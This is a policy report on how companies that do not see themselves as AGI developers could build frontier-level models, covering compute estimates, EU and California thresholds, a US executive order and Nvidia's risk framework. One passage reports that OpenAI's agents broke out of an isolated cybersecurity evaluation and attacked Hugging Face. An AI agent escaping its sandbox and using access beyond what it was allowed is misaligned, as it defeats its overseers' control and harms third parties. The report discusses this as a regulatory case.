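# How companies that do not consider themselves AGI developers would notice they have become one

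## What it means to become an AGI developer without deciding to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Some researchers define it more loosely, as AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, while others also require it to perform at or above human level. A few companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they intend to build AGI. Many more train large AI models for other purposes, such as designing chips, driving cars, ranking videos or completing code, and would not call themselves AGI developers. Could one of these companies build AGI anyway, and how would it find out?

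In this report, an AGI developer is any company whose models are broad and capable enough to raise what people in the field call frontier risks, whatever the company calls itself. Such a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or it could escape its developer's control. Companies that expect these risks write safety policies and run tests, but a company that thinks of itself as a carmaker has little reason to do either.

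A company's description of itself is a poor guide to whether it has become an AGI developer. A company describes itself by what it sells, while a model's abilities depend on its size, data and training, so the description can become inaccurate without anyone being dishonest. A coding assistant may know a lot of chemistry because the text it learned from contained chemistry, even if nobody at the company has ever asked it a chemistry question. Even the people who build the most advanced models cannot readily predict everything those models will be able to do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes should draw the line, adds that some abilities may stay unknown for a while after development has finished.

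### Models, training and compute

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Its parameters are numerical weights that training adjusts gradually as the model processes the data in small pieces called tokens (in text, a token is a short word or part of one). Post-training follows this first large run and consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A base model is a trained model that another developer uses as the starting point for further training. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools or controlling a machine.

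A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest ability of its time, so the label keeps moving. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Lawmakers mostly draw the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The usual estimate is:

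training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the model uses, and working out how to adjust those parameters takes about four more operations for each. Only active parameters count because many large models consist of separate parts and send each token through only a few of them, which hold a small share of the total parameters.

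Suppose a logistics company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters in the calculation by mistake would make the estimate ten times too high and wrongly put the company well over the threshold. If a second company downloads the finished model and trains it on another trillion tokens, its own training uses an estimated 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the original, but the resulting model draws on both runs.

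A company can easily calculate a training run's compute before the run begins, but it can predict the model's abilities from that figure much less reliably. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk, and points out that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a strong model.

### Four routes

The most obvious way to become an AGI developer without deciding to is to keep scaling up an in-house model. Each larger model serves the company's product better, so each year the company funds the next one, and no single step looks like a change of business. Larger models become more general when they are trained on broader data, and even a narrow product can give a company good reason to broaden its data. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the example of translation, a bounded task that a system would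 still do better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Drexler used the example to argue that broad knowledge need not produce strategic behaviour, which may well be true of a system that only ever translates. But further training could put the model's knowledge to other uses.

A company can also start from another developer's base model. It then skips the most expensive stage and inherits whatever the original training put in, including abilities that neither party has looked for. Staff who spent a few weeks fine-tuning the model on customer-service transcripts will naturally think of it as a customer-service model. This route is the least visible in the company's own accounts, as the invented example shows.

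Drexler's report is mainly about joining narrow systems into a general one. Drexler proposed looking at AI as a collection of services that each perform some task, including coordinating other services, whereas much of the earlier writing had pictured general AI as a single mind-like agent. He pictured the space of possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. A service that develops new services fills any gaps between the tiles. A coordinating system represents each incoming task as a point in a mathematical space, where similar tasks lie close together, and passes it to the nearest service. This matching step was already ordinary engineering in 2019. Drexler cites an algorithm that Alibaba used to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers.

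Drexler concludes that a broad, extensible and well-integrated set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". If that is right, no single component has to be general, and a company could test every one of its models, find each of them narrow, and still own a general system. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A single language model has much of the breadth he had expected to come from many models. In practice, services now tend to be integrated around a language model. Sexton describes software platforms, often called harnesses, that let a model control a computer, and notes that the model is not always a frontier model. A rule that covers only models will therefore not account for the capabilities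 the platform adds.

The last route, which can follow any of the others, is to use a strong model only inside the company, to write its code, label its data or plan its experiments. Customers can't complain about such a model and outside researchers can't probe it, which removes most of the chances for someone outside to ask, before the company does, whether it has become an AGI developer. The company also doesn't need to launch the model, and a launch is when it would ordinarily ask its lawyers about what it is releasing.

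### High-Flyer, which said so

DeepSeek is a useful contrast because it declared AGI as its goal from the start, so nobody there had to notice that it had become an AGI developer. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, said in April 2023 that it would expand beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported. In May it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group. That same month its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to the journalist 于 (2023), published in English as *The Madness of High-Flyer*. Asked whether the new company would train a general model or one for a field such as finance, he replied, "We're going to do AGI." Three years later, Sexton listed a DeepSeek model among the seven.

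Before the announcement, according to Liang, the fund's stock of processors grew from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Its first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and its second, begun in 2021, about 1 billion. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for investing alone, and attributed the rest mainly to curiosity about what AI could do. According to 于, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors in 2023, and one of them was a fund. For about two years, then, High-Flyer had the hardware to train a large language model but had not told the public that it meant to. It may have intended to all along, as Liang says he had believed since his student days that AI would change the world. But until April 2023, an outsider relying on the company's description of itself would have considered it a finance company.

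### How outsiders have counted

Outsiders have tried to list every active AGI project. Using public information, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Baum's 2017 survey had found 45 in 30 countries, but most of the increase came from better searching. The 2020 survey concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Six of those Baum missed had no public presence that year, so no search could have found them.

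They generally did not require a project to use the term "AGI". A project counted if it was working towards something that people would consider AGI or human-level intelligence. They made an exception for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's large models. They left out projects that did only deep learning unless building AGI was a project's stated goal, because there were far too many to survey individually and including them all would have shown little more than how common deep learning was.

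That is a sensible choice for three people with a few months, but it makes the count depend on how projects describe themselves, in the area where self-description turned out to matter most. Their appendix of exclusions looks odd now. It lists Intel as "Not explicitly AGI" and Google Brain as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI", though Google Brain's researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out Einstein, the AI project of the software company Salesforce, because they found no AGI research there, though its chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI. They left out Covariant, a robotics company, for lack of information, although one of its founders had spoken of building "general AI for robotics".

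Conversely, some projects professed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. A separate appendix lists these, including a checkers program and a library for handling dates and times.

### No agreed alarm

If neither a company's name for itself nor an outside list can settle whether it is an AGI developer, a clear event may not settle it either. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that no event will be so clear that everybody recognises it. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions,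 students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others seem alarmed, so the whole group appears calm.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire, but it doesn't have this effect. He expects many signs that AGI is coming, all of them open to dispute. The impressive tasks that computers master first tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated, so people can respond to every success by saying the task was easier than it looked. Many said this about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Yudkowsky thinks they were largely right. Most experts also can't see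 what is coming, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know and almost everybody else is reasoning from average knowledge. Even Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped to achieve it.

Yudkowsky was describing AI researchers as a whole, but the description also fits a team at a robotics or software company fairly well. Its engineers know their own product but do not have access to the leading laboratories' results. If their model does something nobody trained it to do, the comfortable explanation is that the task was easy, and their colleagues do not look worried either.

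Yudkowsky's argument is limited because its historical examples are forecasts that failed, and he does not compare them with forecasts that succeeded. More importantly, he is concerned with predicting when AGI will arrive, whereas a company wants to know about a model it already has and can test. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, does not require agreement about whether the model is an AGI. One reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, so it might be enough to pick some fairly arbitrary advance and train people to respond to it. In AI policy this is called a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges a company to test, report or add safeguards. This seems a good answer to Yudkowsky for any company that has set a trigger, but a company that does not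 think the subject concerns it will not have set one.

### The case that nobody does this by accident

Sceptics have a strong case that this worry is far-fetched. Training at the frontier is among the most deliberate things a company can do. According to *Legal Considerations*, a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP cost over $100 million in 2024. Before such a run, a company has to secure thousands of scarce processors, hire people who know how to run them together, assemble trillions of tokens of data and approve the spending. It can also estimate the compute in advance. Making a model general requires broad training data as well. A model trained only on driving footage learns about roads, and it will not learn virology unless someone trains it on text about virology. A company with a world-class general model would also want to sell it, and could hardly do that without noticing what it had. The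 record so far supports the sceptics. All seven developers on Sexton's list set out to build general models, and High-Flyer, the most unlikely parent company among them, announced its aim before DeepSeek existed.

Much of this is right, and a company is very unlikely to stumble into a frontier-scale training run from scratch. But a company that spends deliberately may still not know what the resulting system can do. Directors can approve $100 million for a better driving system, with a clear plan and full accounts, and never ask whether the result could help with a cyberattack.

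The cost argument also weakens once a company starts from another developer's model. Liang told 于 in 2023 that original research was expensive, but that a company content to replicate existing models could manage in a few tries, or could fine-tune from published work, "so the cost is very low". Costs at a given scale have been falling too, and large runs are becoming common. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by June 2025, and a projection of 239 by 2030. Those models are unlikely to all come from companies that describe themselves as building AGI.

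The sceptical view can be tested. If it is correct, someone at every company whose models have come near the frontier will have written down the aim of developing AGI beforehand, and the company's safety work will have followed from that aim. The most likely counterexamples are companies that train large models to sell more of another product, such as chips, cars or a code editor.

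## The legal tests a company can apply to itself

The main AI laws do not use AGI as a legal category. Whether they cover a company depends mostly on the size and kind of model it trains, so its lawyer and chief engineer can apply them without first deciding whether it is an AGI developer. Some of the steps are simple arithmetic, but others require the company to find out what its model can do, which it may never have tried.

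Take an invented carmaker that sells cars in Europe and California and has billions of dollars in revenue. It trains a driving model on 20,000 processors, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. They average 40% of that speed, and the run lasts 58 days, or about 5 million seconds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for this, which multiplies the number of processors by the time, the peak speed and the average utilisation:

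20,000 × (5 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The engineer could also base the estimate on the numbers of parameters and tokens. The Commission accepts any method, as long as the company judges the estimate accurate to within 30% and writes down its assumptions.

### Europe's test for a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition includes nothing an engineer can measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission suggested a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and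 reason, and it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The compute figure is low by current standards. Developers use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data, and the carmaker used 400 times as much.

The shortcut can misclassify models in both directions, and the Commission allows for that. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and generates text, but the rules don't cover it if transcription is all it can do competently. They also don't cover a model of the same size that plays chess or simulates the weather or another physical system, because it doesn't produce the listed outputs. A model that doesn't meet the shortcut's criteria still counts if it turns out to be general.

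The exemption for narrow models therefore depends on what the model can do, whatever the company trained it for. A transcription model that could also write working software would not qualify. A company that has never tested its model outside its own product cannot honestly claim the exemption until it has done so.

A company that provides a general-purpose model has fairly modest duties. It must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's interpretation of the Act is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own interpretation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

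### Systemic risk and the two-week deadline

The duties that concern dangerous capabilities begin at a higher threshold. If a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

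The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs and reserve processors in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. The carmaker's run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the fifteenth day. If the model is general-purpose, the two weeks begin when the company knows from its plans that the run will pass the threshold, which is probably before the first day. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting during and after training, because any further training it does counts as development of the same model.

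Convention partly determines which compute counts. A provider includes the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data (text or images that a model produces for use in training). If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

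It can also leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This could matter a great deal for a company that does not expect to be near the frontier, because the company could gain much of a very strong model's ability by distilling it into its own model, and report only a small amount of compute.

A company over the threshold can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced. It must support this with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Preparing this argument is perhaps the step in these laws most likely to show an unsuspecting company what it has built, because the carmaker has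 to measure its model to argue that it is weak.

### Starting from another company's model

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It assumes that this much further training will change the model significantly. If the original carried systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified version does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties.

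Few companies currently reach the one-third threshold. The European Commission says the high threshold lets most businesses adapt models freely, and describes the rule as mainly a precaution for the future. The rule already matters to firms such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, which heavily retrains other companies' models.

Large laboratories usually keep their compute secret. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third rule with a fixed amount. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The modifier may therefore acquire duties it would not have had if the original developer had published its figure.

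A company can also cross the systemic-risk line by building on another company's model. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the line, and a robotics company trains it further with another 3 × 10²⁴. Because the added compute is more than a third of the original, the robotics company becomes a provider. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights a model starts from, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The robotics company would therefore have to notify the Commission, even though it used just over a quarter of the total training compute.

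### California's test

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition quoted by the California Department of Technology counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute.

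The word "initiated" means a company can come under the law on the first day of a run, long before it has a working model or a customer. The carmaker would need to run its processors for about 145 days, instead of 58, to pass 10²⁶. If it planned such a run, it would become a frontier developer when training began.

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year counts as a large frontier developer and has additional duties. The law includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any business that controls the developer, is under its control or has the same owner, so a carmaker could not avoid these duties by moving its AI team into a small subsidiary. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also send California periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, a duty that can apply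 even to a company that never releases its model.

Read literally, California's definitions may not cover any developer of a frontier model that passes from one company to another. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company used enough compute itself to be a frontier developer. In Europe, the first company would already have had to notify the Commission.

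New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company's lawyer still has to check each statute's definitions, because a small difference in how two states count compute could mean that only one of their laws covers a given model.

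### A federal test with a secret threshold

The US government took another approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. It sets no compute threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as one.

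This test comes closer to what a company would want to know because it measures an ability directly. But the company cannot run the test itself. It can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

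The main weakness of these tests here is that someone at the company has to think to apply them. OpenAI or Google will do so routinely, but a carmaker's lawyers would need some reason to suspect that their driving model could break into computers.

### One carmaker, five models

The carmaker's answers depend on details that its board might see as engineering choices. In each of the first four cases below, the training behind the finished model totals 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

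| The carmaker's model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns camera images into steering and braking, and does nothing else | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | Outside: below 10²⁶ |
| Also converses with passengers and can write about many subjects | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk; notify within two weeks | Outside: below 10²⁶ |
| Has the same abilities, but the carmaker added 1.2 × 10²⁵ to another company's 2.8 × 10²⁵ | The carmaker becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties, having added 43% | Outside: below 10²⁶ |
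| Has the same abilities, but the carmaker added 0.8 × 10²⁵ to another company's 3.2 × 10²⁵ | The carmaker is not a provider, having added 25% | Outside: below 10²⁶ |
| A conversational successor that the carmaker plans to train from scratch with 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk; notify once the plan is known | A large frontier developer from the day training begins |

The fourth answer changes if the carmaker cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute. The carmaker's own 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is above the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴, so it would become a provider.

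The federal order places no obligation on the carmaker in any row of the table. Whether the government would call the model a covered frontier model depends on how skilled the model is at cyber operations, which the table doesn't show.

The carmaker might also keep the conversational model to itself and use it to write the software for its cars. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when the internal process is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Writing the cars' software arguably qualifies. Using the model only for early research does not, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could keep a very capable model in that research phase for a long time.

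### Why driving, robot and recommendation models usually fall outside

A pure driving model falls outside the EU rules because it outputs steering and braking rather than language, images or video. A robot model outputs movements of joints and grippers, and a recommendation model outputs a ranking of items, so the shortcut doesn't cover them either, however much compute they use. A platform could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system that only ranks videos and still have nothing to notify.

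That seems right if the model is narrow, but narrowness becomes harder to judge once engineers add language so that the system can follow instructions or explain itself. If a robot model can still write ordinary text, it satisfies the shortcut, and the company has to show that the model can't do much else. The same applies to a carmaker that trains a model to generate video of imaginary streets from written descriptions.

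Robot models are hard to classify even when they don't use language. A model that can fold laundry, clear a table and assemble a shelf seems to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, although all of them are physical. The Commission's exception for general models that fail the shortcut could apply, but none of the Commission's examples is close enough to settle the question.

California's statute limits its scope largely through the term "foundation model", which requires a model to be trained on broad data, adaptable, and designed for generality of output. The last condition makes the company's own view of its product part of the legal test. Engineers who set out to build a driving system can sincerely say that they did not design it for generality, even if it turned out general. The European exemption is better on this point because it depends on the model's abilities, though it helps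 only if someone checks them.

### What a company below the line can conclude

The 10²⁶ figure goes back at least to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had found models above this threshold to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

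Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the figure is a poor guide. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that this total includes post-training and quotes the statement that "in many cases they used considerably less". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier when they came out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the 2026 models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and one reader who replied to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had.

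A company at 4 × 10²⁵ operations can therefore conclude that SB 53 does not cover it, but it can conclude very little about how capable its model is. The model could be strong, since a competitor has built frontier models below the same threshold. But McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, and a carmaker would probably get less from each operation, especially if it spent most of them on footage of roads. A carmaker that starts from a model trained by an efficient laboratory, however, benefits from that laboratory's methods.

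In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish attributes the omission to the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Unlike OpenAI, where everybody knew they were working on frontier models, a company that did not know would have had even less reason to think that a model below the threshold needed watching.

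Falling below the compute threshold is less conclusive in Europe (10²⁵ operations) than in California (10²⁶). A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models counts as having systemic risk under the Act, whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, so a company with a small and very capable model could have all the obligations of a systemic-risk provider without being prompted to check.

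The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, although IT之家 reports that the company expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the figure is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that a draft federal bill using it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he later put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and warned that compliance costs would favour the richest laboratories.

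Anthropic's statement, published four days after those remarks, suggests that the hundredfold gap is much too large for at least one leading developer. Sacks's point about the future is stronger. If training keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year, including many whose models are nowhere near the frontier. That might be useful for the companies in this report, because a threshold low enough to surprise them would at least make them check. It would also create a lot of paperwork about models that turn out to be harmless.

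Some developers are looking for a better measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan finds it useful for forecasting a model's strength but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that took a mediocre base model and trained it very well on coding tasks would see nothing unusual in its pretraining loss.

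### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the search for a better model threshold is largely a mistake, and that a law on frontier AI should apply to large AI developers as companies. It could apply once a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set level. US financial regulation already works partly this way, and regulators can designate individual non-bank firms for closer supervision.

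Their case rests largely on a change in how developers improve their models. In September 2024, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved through reinforcement learning and spending more compute on each answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training threshold does not count the compute a model uses while answering. Developers also have a reason to keep their models just under any published threshold.

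A company also has to work out what counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether synthetic data counts, what to do about failed runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. The Commission answered several of these questions eleven days later, so regulators can settle them, but its answers are conventions, and some, like the one on distillation, are generous. Nobody has settled another question Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, which is whether a new model trained below the threshold should count if the company used a covered model to discover its more efficient design.

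A company-level rule would handle some of the routes described earlier better than a model threshold does. It would cover models that a company never releases, and general systems that a company assembles from many narrow models, as Drexler envisaged. It would also be easier to apply than a test of capabilities, because the finance director knows what the company spent last year even if nobody knows what its models can do.

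The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 expert report that shaped SB 53, argues instead that a company's size can be misleading in AI, because a small firm such as DeepSeek can have a very large effect while huge firms in other industries may only be exploring the technology. A law that covered companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI would apply to the invented carmaker if it spent $2 billion on automated driving, even if its models could only drive, but would not apply to a start-up that spent $20 million retraining a powerful open model.

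Spending is also partly subjective. A carmaker that regards its driving model as vehicle engineering may well book the cost that way, so whether the law applies would again depend on how the company sees itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule suits the risk they have in mind, which comes from the five to ten American firms they count at the frontier. It is less suited to a company that reaches the frontier cheaply by building on someone else's model. A law could apply when a company passes either a spending threshold or a model threshold. SB 53 uses revenue only to add duties for companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a rich company whose capable model falls below 10²⁶ operations.

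California may change its definitions. The law requires the California Department of Technology to review them every year and recommend updates to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until June 2026. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

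## Nvidia: a chip company that trains general models

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, mainly the graphics processors (GPUs) that other companies use to train and run AI models. It also trains large models itself. Unlike the invented carmaker, it already has a written policy on frontier risks, so its case shows whether such a policy helps a company notice what it has built.

Nvidia's policy, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025 and states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". It is one of the safety frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. On 4 June 2026 the company released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia (2026) called it "frontier-scale" in its model card, the description that a developer publishes with a model.

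On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Nemotron 4, a new family of models for software agents that write code and do office work. The first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. According to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), two more will follow, Ultra for the most complex tasks and Lightning for routine, low-cost ones.

The 2025 statement may well have been accurate. Nvidia dates Nemotron 3 Ultra to between December 2025 and April 2026, so it could have started the model after publishing the policy. If so, within ten months the company went from having no frontier models in development to releasing one it called frontier-scale. Simkin and colleagues promised to review the policy regularly, but a yearly review could have missed the whole project.

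### How Nvidia scores its models

While designing a product, Nvidia's staff give it a preliminary risk score from 1 to 5. They rate its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy separately, and the highest rating becomes the score. The table gives the main examples from the policy.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Recommendation engines, object detection, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
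| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Predictable agent | The same |
| 3 | Robotics, transport, healthcare | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Unpredictable agent | Engineers also document safeguards and review them periodically |
| 4 | Defence and security | "Wide-variety of distinct capabilities" | Acts alone under human oversight | A detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit |
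| 5 | None listed | "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | Acts without the user's approval | A detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee |

The same technology can therefore get different scores. A model that detects objects on a shop's shelves is low-risk, while one that detects surgical instruments scores higher because a mistake could injure a patient. Ordinary safeguards don't lower the preliminary score, so a self-driving car's vision system stays at 3 even if it works perfectly. Restricting how people can use a model does lower the score. Nvidia could move a model from 5 to 4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and technically preventing its use outside them, but such use is hard to prevent when people can download the model and run it themselves.

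Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems, but believe these factors are "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". They have a point, because a small model acting without supervision in a hospital can do harm that no one could predict from its training compute, and developers have built frontier models with less compute than California's threshold. Nvidia's method also gives engineers a reason to think about autonomy, which neither the European nor the Californian threshold measures.

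The assessment's weakness is that staff score a model by what they design it to do, before there is a model to test. A recommendation engine scores 1 for capabilities because it is designed only to make recommendations. If its engineers built it on a large language model, it might also be able to write malicious software, but at level 1 they only have to document their test results, and they would probably test just its recommendations. Nvidia repeats the assessment when, for example, a component changes significantly or a serious hazard occurs, but an unexpected ability would change the score only if somebody had already noticed it.

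Nemotron 3 Ultra would probably score 4 or 5. Nvidia describes it as a general-purpose model for complex agents, so its capabilities alone should put it at 4. The difference between 4 and 5 determines whether an independent committee has to approve the model. Which score it gets depends on whether its many capabilities count as "distinct" or "undefined" and on how much oversight its users keep.

### Scoring individual hazards

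In the detailed assessment, staff list the ways in which a product could cause harm and score each one from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors ranges from 0.5 to 2. Hazards get higher numbers if they last longer or are more sudden, harder to detect or more random. A rare, brief, gradual, obvious and localised hazard scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the worst possible hazard scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

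The formula works poorly for catastrophes. Staff might rate the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon as very unlikely (1), permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. They might rate a chatbot that often gives slightly biased answers as very likely (4), intermittent (1), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1), which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The biased chatbot scores as almost twice as risky as the weapon. The formula gives localised hazards a lower rating, but otherwise doesn't account for how many people would be harmed. Simkin and colleagues say that an individual score means little and that the purpose is to compare risks, but in this case the comparison is wrong.

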